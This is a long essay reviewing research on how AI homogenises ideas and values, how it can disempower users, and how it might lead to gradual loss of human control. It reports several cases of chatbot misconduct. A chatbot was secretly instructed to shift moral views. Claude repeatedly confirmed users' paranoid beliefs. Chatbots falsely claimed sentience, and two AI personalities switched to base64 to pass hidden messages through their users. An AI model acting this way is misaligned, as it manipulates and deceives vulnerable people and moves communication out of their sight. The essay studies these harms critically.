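Some studies compare ideas generated by AI with ideas generated by people. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pools five datasets and finds that the AI ideas are less varied. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. These comparisons show what would happen if people handed in AI's work as their own, but they don't measure what ideas people come up with after using AI.

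Testing whether AI makes people's ideas more alike requires experiments in which people work with AI. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) found only six that measured variety, from four studies with 1,017 participants in total. On average, people who had AI help produced ideas that were about 0.86 standard deviations less varied than those of people without it. This is a large effect, but with so few experiments, the true effect could plausibly be half that size.

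The most extreme case in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) is a reanalysis of ideas for a new toy. Only 6 per cent of the ideas from ChatGPT were unlike any other in the set, compared with all of the ideas from people working alone. The review also describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games. The players improved, and their opening moves became more alike across the platform. Chess players choose their own moves, so AI seems to have changed how they use their own judgment, not only what they copy from a screen.

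*Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* counted the new ideas contributed by visual artists and found a different result. After the release of Stable Diffusion, a free image generator that anyone can modify, artists who used AI contributed new ideas faster than those who didn't. After the release of Midjourney, a closed product, a small group of users contributed most of the new ideas, but the contributors became more varied once open tools arrived.

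This can be true even if AI also makes most images more alike. Suppose a town has ten different cafés, and then ninety branches of one chain open, along with two cafés of new kinds. Two cafés picked at random are now much more likely to be the same, yet the town has more kinds of café than before. Average similarity and the number of new ideas can both go up, so a study that measures only one will miss the change in the other.

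### Whether people's values become more alike

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values directly. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas in turn. In one, a man has to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where he and his partner like living. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and answered questions about what mattered to them. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed text written by AI.

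The people who had talked to a chatbot moved towards personal concerns, such as success, and away from social ones. They moved 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers did, on a scale based on ratings from 1 to 6, and all three chatbots had nearly the same effect. By the third dilemma, which everyone faced without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, which may explain some of the shift.

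But Rahman and colleagues didn't detect any convergence in how people ranked their values or in the advice they gave. After the third dilemma, the chatbot users did differ less from one another in how strongly they favoured some values over others, though not in which ones they favoured. The study was better at detecting a shift in the same direction than a change in how much people differed, so it could have missed a small convergence.

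People can all move in the same direction without becoming more alike. Suppose three people score −1, 0 and 1 on a scale where a positive score means putting personal concerns first. If each moves up by 0.4, they score −0.6, 0.4 and 1.4. They are as far apart as before, but now two of them put personal concerns first, up from one. That could change the result of a vote, and someone who watched only for a loss of variety would miss the shift.

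A chatbot that tries to change people's minds can have a longer effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. The participants then talked to a chatbot that had been secretly told to raise ratings below 5 and lower those above it. Ratings that started low rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and ratings that started high fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Two weeks later, the averages were 4.7 and 6.8. The participants rated this chatbot no more convincing than one that talked to them about other things.

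Those instructions pushed every rating towards the middle, so they would make people's judgments more alike if everyone talked to the same chatbot. But extreme ratings also tend to drift towards the middle when people rate again. The comparison ratings initially averaged about 5.5, so they wouldn't show that drift clearly, although Teng and colleagues say further checks rule it out as the explanation.

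Different AI models may push people's values in different directions. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people who talked to a model built to follow moral rules came to favour rules more strongly, while those who talked to a model built to judge actions by their results came to favour results. If half a country used one of these models and half used the other, its citizens' values might end up further apart. A persuasive model makes a population more alike only if most people use it or if rival models push in the same direction. The similar value rankings in *Knowing But Not Doing* are a reason to take the second possibility seriously, but no experiment has yet shown ordinary chatbots making people's values converge.

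### A loop between people and models

People influence the models too, because companies train models on what people write and which answers they prefer. In laboratory experiments by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, AI systems passed biases on to the people who used them, and repeated exchanges between people and AI could strengthen a bias. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) draw on this work but point out that much of the evidence comes from artificial tasks such as sorting images into two groups. They wanted to know what would happen if people and models kept influencing each other.

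They hypothesize that a population in such a loop will eventually settle on false beliefs and hold them too firmly for new evidence to change. They support this with a mathematical model in which one AI system and $N-1$ people all try to estimate the same number, such as the heaviest load that the footbridge can carry.

1. Each person keeps taking measurements, which contain random errors.
2. Everyone tells the AI system their current estimate and how confident they are in it.
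3. The system combines the estimates, but multiplies each person's stated confidence by $\lambda_1$, which represents how strongly it learns from people.
4. It tells everyone the result.
5. Each person combines that result with their own measurements, after multiplying the system's confidence by $\lambda_2$, which represents how far they trust it.
6. They tell the system their new estimates, and the process repeats.

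People make this mistake when they treat the system's answer as independent evidence. That answer already contains what they told the system earlier, so they count their own measurements twice. The system then learns from their overconfident estimates and passes them on again.

Each round trip from the system to the people and back multiplies old confidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this factor is less than 1, old errors fade and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. If it is more than 1, old confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add evidence at only a steady rate. The new measurements soon hardly count, and the group becomes more and more certain of an estimate based on its earliest errors.

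With 100 people and both trust levels at 0.2, the number is $100 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 4$, so after five round trips the early confidence counts for $4^5 = 1{,}024$ times as much as it should. If both trust levels are 0.05, the number is 0.25 and the early errors fade.

In this model, a chatbot with millions of users wouldn't necessarily lock in false beliefs. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a system with more users would probably give each of them less weight. If it averaged its users, $\lambda_1$ would be $1/(N-1)$ and the number would reduce to $\lambda_2$. Lock-in would then happen only if people trusted the system's stated confidence more than their own. People can also check facts, and AI systems learn from more than their users' opinions. The model shows how double counting could lock a group into false beliefs, but it isn't evidence that this has happened to any real group.

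Qiu and colleagues next simulated 100 people who held real opinions from a Reddit debating forum. These simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority that had read all their opinions. On each of four topics, including whether a falling population is good for future generations, their opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. However, one small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played every simulated person and the authority, and copies of one model may agree much more readily than real people would.

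The real-world data come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. The researchers measured how varied the ideas in people's messages were, mainly in messages that touched on morality, politics or religion. On those subjects, variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. In the main analysis, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures indicated a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

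Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops happened. A message to a chatbot shows what someone wants help with, which may have little to do with what they believe. A woman who asks for help with a speech against the death penalty may be practising for a debate. People may also use a new version for different jobs because it is better at them, even if it has learned nothing from its users' opinions. So the data fit both the lock-in hypothesis and less worrying explanations.

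### When convergence does harm

If everyone learned from one chatbot what sets off the alarms on the footbridge, they could all make the same mistake, like the 101 voters who copied one source. People should therefore keep separate ways of checking the answer, even though they don't need a variety of opinions about it for its own sake.

Variety in a town's values matters because people with unusual values often notice harms that the majority overlooks. If most residents ask AI models that tend to give the most common moral reasons, the few who care about something else, such as keeping a field where their grandparents are buried, may find it harder to make their case or get others to see why it matters. The town could then make a worse decision even if no one got any facts wrong.

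Losing moral variety isn't always bad. Hardly anyone now defends slavery, and we are better off for it. It matters how people came to agree. Someone who changed her mind after hearing an argument can repeat the argument, and other people can test it. Teng and colleagues' participants moved towards the middle because a chatbot had instructions to move them there, and they would have moved the other way if its instructions had been different. If a whole population came to agree for a reason like that, their agreement would be no evidence that they were right.

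When AI makes stories and emails more alike, the harm depends on who is affected. Someone who reads one story is better off if AI has improved it, but may get bored after fifty similar ones. A Japanese employee whose emails start to sound American might be pleased if she wanted that, but she might also lose a way of showing respect that her colleagues would have recognised.

### Ways to restore variety

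The simplest remedy is to ask for variety. Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method meant to vary the models' word choices, but 61 per cent of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8. They argue that developers also need to change how they train models, so that users get varied answers without any effort. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request, telling models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to work out what most models would say and then do something else. Among the answers they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. A company could add such instructions without showing them to users. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and nobody checked whether the stranger metaphors were good.

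People could also consult several AI systems, but Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may not provide real variety. Giving the systems different roles might work better. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that specialised assistants could show writers a wider range of possibilities than one general assistant, though they could also distract them. For writing across cultures, *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* recommends tools that adapt to how people communicate and don't treat one style as neutral.

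Qiu and colleagues doubt that personalised assistants would solve the whole problem. People who get different answers have less reason to converge, but Qiu and colleagues think personalisation would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, because in their model a person can become trapped in a loop with her own assistant. Suppose the engineer's assistant learns that she likes the strain gauge, and her colleague's learns that he thinks it was a waste of money. They would go on disagreeing, which would preserve the variety of opinion, but each might never hear the best argument for the other side.

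## Whether people keep control of their choices when joined to AI

People can disagree about everything and still have little control over their own choices. If each resident's AI assistant picked a cause for her and wrote to the local council about it on her behalf, the council would get widely varied letters but would not learn from them what any resident wanted.

Suppose the engineer's assistant now runs inspections for all the city's bridges. She would lose some of her agency if she came to pursue goals that weren't her own, for example if she cared about keeping bridges open only because the assistant praised her for it. She would also lose some if nobody in her office could check the assistant's judgment any longer, or if it had signed twenty-year contracts that she couldn't cancel.

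Delegating work doesn't have to involve any of this. She can have the assistant schedule the inspections, then check the schedule herself once a month and take the job back if she dislikes it. She might forget how to draw up a schedule, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge?* that losing a skill isn't always losing power. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with GPS. As a rough test, delegation is going well if a change in her considered wishes would change the results.

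### What people ask Claude to decide

Sharma and colleagues looked for people losing control of their choices in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that she has false beliefs about the world, makes value judgments that aren't authentically hers, or acts against her values. In their example, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

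A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly rated each conversation's *potential* to disempower the user, from none to severe. Occasionally asking what Claude thinks about a question of values counts as mild, while trusting only Claude's ethical guidance counts as severe. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
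|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| A severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software | Under 1% |

Severe cases are rare, although 0.076 per cent of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. The 8 per cent figure is easy to misread, because a conversation can count as moderate when the user regularly asks what to do about important decisions. That is delegation, and Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone needn't disempower anyone.

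The worrying cases go well beyond asking for advice. Some users had Claude write all their romantic messages, choose the emojis, and decide how many hours to wait before sending them. A few later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Others told Claude they suspected people were following them, and Claude repeatedly confirmed the suspicion as it grew. Claude seldom invented the false belief and more often agreed too readily with one the user already had.

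Regret is an imperfect sign of lost control, because people also regret messages they wrote without help. Some of the worst cases involve no regret, since most users who adopted a distorted belief kept believing it. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, partly because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

They also examined conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, and so did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Conversations with signs of regretted actions were rated lower. A company that trained its models only to win approval could therefore reward the wrong behaviour. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, because the people who leave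 ratings may have changed as well as Claude.

Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and Claude models rated the conversations, most of which were with another Claude model. If Claude models tend to miss the same kind of bad advice, one could give it and another could rate it as harmless. The researchers compared the ratings with human ones and found that over 95 per cent were within one level, but there are only four levels, so a rating of "moderate" counts as close to "severe". The conversations are private, so outsiders can't check them. They can use the researchers' published instructions to rate another company's chatbot, and until someone does, we won't know how typical Claude is. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason for caution, but it is unlikely to explain why its researchers reported that customers tend to like conversations that may be bad for them.

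### Posts with two signatures

Some users come to think of themselves and a chatbot as a unit. The researcher Adele Lopez described many of them in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), after reading hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts. Around April 2025, people who mostly used OpenAI's GPT-4o began reporting that they had "awakened" a personality in it. They called the pair a "dyad" and signed their posts with both names. They gradually stopped posting about their earlier interests, and the AI wrote more and more of each post, until in some cases it wrote everything.

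In one exchange that Lopez found, two of these AI personalities switched to base64, a simple way of encoding text. The people involved presumably kept passing messages back and forth without knowing what was in them. They could have checked with a free decoding tool, as Lopez did, but they seem to have stopped trying.

Most of these people describe a close relationship between two separate beings. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reproduces a post signed "Kai & Nam", and the two names suggest that the writer didn't see the pair as one being. A few users describe a closer connection. One quoted by CivAI says the AI becomes the other half of your brain. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) includes a user who believed in mind-to-mind communication with a chatbot.

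These accounts are evidence of what people believe, but they give us no reason to think that any minds have joined. The chatbot received only text. The pair may look highly unified, but when one party writes everything, the two can never disagree in public.

It is harder to say what these users have lost. Lopez compares many of the AI personalities to parasites, because they reinforce false beliefs and get people to spread them. A commenter on the post objects that the users may simply be kind. If you believed a sentient being trapped in a chatbot needed help, you might post strange messages for it too. This seems right about many of them, and suggests that their goal of helping is still their own. But they have lost the habit of checking whether there is anyone to help. Lopez answers that the chatbots also made users feel specially important, and if that feeling keeps them posting, their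 goals have changed as well.

Closeness to a chatbot can also make a person more independent. One participant in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), an interview study of people with AI companions, said putting feelings about identity and ethics into words had sharpened their views. Another had become more confident and wanted more human company, though they couldn't tell how much of this came from the AI's constant affirmation.

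### How common this is

Nobody knows how many people believe they share a mind with a chatbot. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* reports Lopez's estimate that the wider phenomenon reached about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, but calls the number uncertain. Lopez found the accounts by hand, looking for a particular writing style, so the search would have missed people who never posted and may have counted some who were only playing along.

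Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of only 19 people, and every log came with a report of psychological harm. The sample is therefore useful for studying how conversations go wrong, but not for estimating how often they do. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of flattery or excessive agreement, and in about a fifth the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Claims of sentience were more common in longer conversations, which may have been because the claims kept people talking or because people who talked for longer drew them out.

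Medical records have a different gap, because they can miss chatbot use that patients don't mention. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* searched more than three years of records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found 28 patients whose psychosis seemed to involve their use of AI. For most of them, AI had amplified ideas they already had. Another 28 had delusions *about* AI but no record of talking to one, so a patient's mention of AI isn't enough reason to blame a chatbot. In Denmark, researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness, according to Neuroscience News, and Moore and colleagues report that they found 38 whom a chatbot may have harmed. PsyPost notes that doctors there don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the researchers could find only patients who had brought the subject up.

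*The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, adds that "AI-associated psychosis" isn't an established diagnosis and that the evidence can't show that chatbots cause it. None of these studies separately counted people who believed they had merged with a machine, so their totals would combine belief in a shared mind with other delusions, such as those about surveillance.

### When the device is in the brain

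A person can reread what a chatbot wrote and decide she disagrees, but with a brain implant she may find it harder to tell which part of a decision came from the device.

Lyreskog and colleagues found very little research on how it feels to have one's brain linked to another, so they turned to people who use brain-computer interfaces. Users can feel alienated from a device that is poorly integrated with what they are doing. Once they get used to a device, they often act without thinking of it as something they are using.

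Frederic Gilbert, an ethicist, and his colleagues interviewed six people with epilepsy who had received an experimental implant that warned them when a seizure was likely. Some felt more in control of their lives and more like themselves, while others were distressed and felt that they had lost control. Six interviews are too few to show which reaction is more common, but a warning could plausibly strengthen someone's agency because she still decides what to do about it.

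When an implant acts on the engineer's behalf, her feeling of control is weaker evidence that she is in control. Suppose her implant types what she intends to say, and a language model finishes her sentences. She begins "I think the bridge" and the model adds "can stay open until spring". If the words appear quickly and sound like her, she may feel that she wrote them. The more smoothly the device works, the less reason she has to check whether she agrees. Researchers could test her by occasionally replacing the model's ending with its opposite and seeing whether she objected. If she accepted both endings as her own, they could not tell from her sense of authorship who had made the decision.

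### Who answers for what linked minds do

Suppose a hundred inspectors wear brain interfaces, and an AI system combines their signals into a decision to close a bridge. An ambulance has to take a longer route, and a patient dies. None of the inspectors chose to close the bridge, and some didn't know the decision was about a bridge.

Lyreskog and colleagues think that our usual ideas of shared responsibility fit such a case badly, because they depend on people intending to act together. The inspectors, like the three linked monkeys, may not have intended to do so. It may also be unclear whose intentions were at work, since a link might give someone a desire or an intention without making its source clear.

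They consider holding the inspectors responsible as separate people, as parts of one very large individual, or as a true collective. The philosophers Neil Levy and Alberto Giubilini set a high standard for collective responsibility. The group must have its own identity and intentions and perform its own action, and its responsibility must be more than the sum of its members' responsibilities. A network that exists for ten seconds to settle one question would be unlikely to meet this standard.

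We might instead try to identify the brain in charge by asking whose cognitive control network directed the action. Lyreskog and colleagues show how this could fail. Several participants' brains might each direct a small part of the action without any of the participants knowing the overall aim. One participant might try to contribute and have no effect, while another makes a large difference without knowing that anything is happening. Information may also be spread so unevenly that only a handful of a thousand participants see everything.

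We can partly work out who was at fault by asking who could have foreseen the harm and prevented it, even if we can't say how many minds were involved. Whoever saw all the data could have done both, as could the people who designed the system to act without a final check. An inspector who contributed one signal about one crack could not have done either, but she might still be at fault for joining a system she had good reason to think was reckless, as someone can be for getting into a car with a drunk driver.

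An AI system's involvement doesn't excuse people who knew what they were doing. Lyreskog and colleagues discuss an argument by Olle Blomberg and Frank Hindriks, who imagine that you bring about something bad together with other people. If robots replaced those people but your intention and contribution stayed the same, you would be no less to blame. Lyreskog and colleagues doubt that we can learn much from this about linked minds, where the intention may not have been yours. But many cases will be simpler. If the engineer wants the bridge closed to spite her colleague and uses the network to close it, she is to blame.

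In *How Brain-to-Brain Interfaces Will Make Things Difficult for Us*, a blog post about the paper, Lyreskog suggests that for now we should pay attention to how a linked system works, what people use it for and whether its effects can be reversed. A regulator can use the answers to decide where to be strict, although they don't settle who is to blame. For example, a network that picks a film needs fewer safeguards than one that closes bridges.

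### A society that no longer needs people

People could keep control of their own AI assistants and still lose control of the society they live in. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could happen through small improvements in AI, without a sudden jump in its abilities or a hostile AI.

One argument is that people have influence over the economy, culture and government partly because those systems need them. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI systems become better and cheaper at one role after another, people will fill fewer of these roles. Each employer or ministry may have a good reason to make the change. But as a system depends less on people, they will find it harder to make it serve them. They may also find it harder to reverse the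 change, because they will have less influence.

Sharma and colleagues think people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they have to compete with independent AI systems. If such teams work faster than people alone, firms will prefer them, even if their work reflects the human members' values less faithfully. More and more important work would then express values that nobody on the team quite holds, although a person approved all of it.

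*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* assume that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption is a weakness, because making advanced AI takes stable power supplies, complicated factories and a lot of cooperation between countries, and a society in which most people were losing their livelihoods might not provide these for long. Angry voters might also stop the process while they still could. But an interruption would help only if people used it to change course, and it might involve a good deal of suffering.

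One could also object that people without jobs can still have power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians are afraid of them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version of the scenario in which people who lose their jobs can't afford to live. A generous pension would prevent that outcome. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners, and under governments that still need those workers. We have no experience of a country where nearly everyone depends on payments and hardly anyone's work is needed. People there might be comfortable but have no say in how the country is run, just as Schneider's nodes can supply a network with data but have no say in what it does.

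AI could also help people defend their interests. A resident would have more influence than she has now if an assistant read every planning application and explained which ones would affect her street. Whether this outweighs the loss depends on whether the council still has to listen to her.

These objections leave the mechanism plausible but unproven. It requires AI systems to outcompete people in most of the roles that give people influence, and institutions to fail to respond in time. Many experts worry about something like it. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) canvassed 386 of them, loss of human agency was their greatest concern, and 56 per cent expected advanced AI to influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. These are opinions, however, and "influence" can include minor effects.

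### More power for whom

A person joined to AI would be able to do far more than before but, like the passenger on the aeroplane, may have little say in where that power takes her. Someone who favours merging could argue that her greater abilities make it odd to say she has lost control, but those abilities may not give her that say.

Suppose the city faces twenty decisions a year about its bridges. Working alone, the engineer has time to make ten, and she decides each as she thinks best. After she joins an AI system, the pair makes all twenty, but in eighteen of them the system would have done the same thing whatever she thought. The pair makes twice as many decisions as she did alone, but only two depend on her, down from ten.

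If the system had instead worked out what she cared about and followed it, a change in her values would have changed all twenty decisions, even if she hadn't looked at most of them, and she would have had twice as much control as before. So the reply can be right, but only if the system's power follows her wishes, and we can't learn whether it does from how much the pair can do.

The system might also change her wishes until they match what it was going to do anyway. She would get everything she wanted, and the pair would seem to agree perfectly. Sharma and colleagues do not count this as empowerment, since a person can act very effectively on values someone else has pressed on her. They warn that, in the extreme case, people might become mere "substrates" through which AI lives.

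Their position relies on a distinction between authentic and imposed values, which is hard to draw because everyone gets values from parents, friends and books. But we can ask whether a person would still endorse a value if she knew how she came to have it. She would usually be content to learn that a friend's good argument had changed her mind. She would probably feel differently if she learned that a company had adjusted her assistant so that she would stop asking for expensive repairs.

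In a complete merger, the new mind would have all the power, and there would be no engineer left to share it.

### Being able to leave

If it is hard to tell from inside a system whether it has changed your goals, it helps to be able to leave. A right to leave is therefore one of the most useful protections for anyone who joins with AI, as long as they can use it in practice.

Leaving an AI is easiest when it is a chatbot, but even then it can be painful. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, many members of the communities that Lopez studied grieved as if a friend or lover had died, and a campaign by users got it back within days. Others had already left on their own, most often because the AI told them a lie too obvious to ignore. People who leave also need other support, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of users who relied heavily on Claude had none.

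This complicates their point about lost skills. The navigator who has forgotten the stars is no worse off while her GPS works, but she can't give it up. A skill that adds nothing while you have a tool may still determine whether you can stop using it. If the engineer's office wants to be able to stop using its assistant, someone there has to keep reading strain gauges, even if the assistant does it better.

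Removing an implant may require surgery, and the patient may not be the one who decides. One of the women in the epilepsy trial came to think of her device as part of herself, but she had to have it removed against her wishes after the company that made it ran out of money. People who join with a machine therefore need protection against being forced to give it up, as well as a way to leave. Before anyone receives such an implant, the maker could be required to set aside enough money to maintain it and to remove it if the patient asks.

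People should also be able to withdraw their consent, so they should be asked for it more than once. A person who has used a system for a year may say she is happy with it because the system has taught her to be. It would be better to disconnect her for a while before asking. The right length of time is uncertain, since the shift in values that Rahman and colleagues found faded quickly, while the one Teng and colleagues found lasted at least two weeks.

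Lyreskog and colleagues list privacy among the usual worries about brain interfaces, including whether a device could extract damaging information and whether users control what happens to their brain data. Privacy also protects the right to leave. Suppose the engineer starts to wonder whether to have her implant switched off. If the system can detect the thought, it could try to change her mind by being more charming or reminding her what she would lose, before she has decided or told anyone. She needs some thoughts that the system can't read, including her doubts about it.

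A right to leave protects whole societies less well. One town could refuse to let AI systems run its services, but if its neighbours became much richer, its young people might move away. Every town might prefer a slower change, yet fall too far behind if it waited alone. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for international coordination and regulation as well as research. Marc Rotenberg, who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that individuals can't be expected to find the errors in complex systems alone. He wants courts, regulators and ombudspersons to be able to challenge automated decisions, and he wants outright bans where a harm could not be reversed once entrenched. A resident who objects to her bridge being closed could then appeal to a person with the authority to open it.
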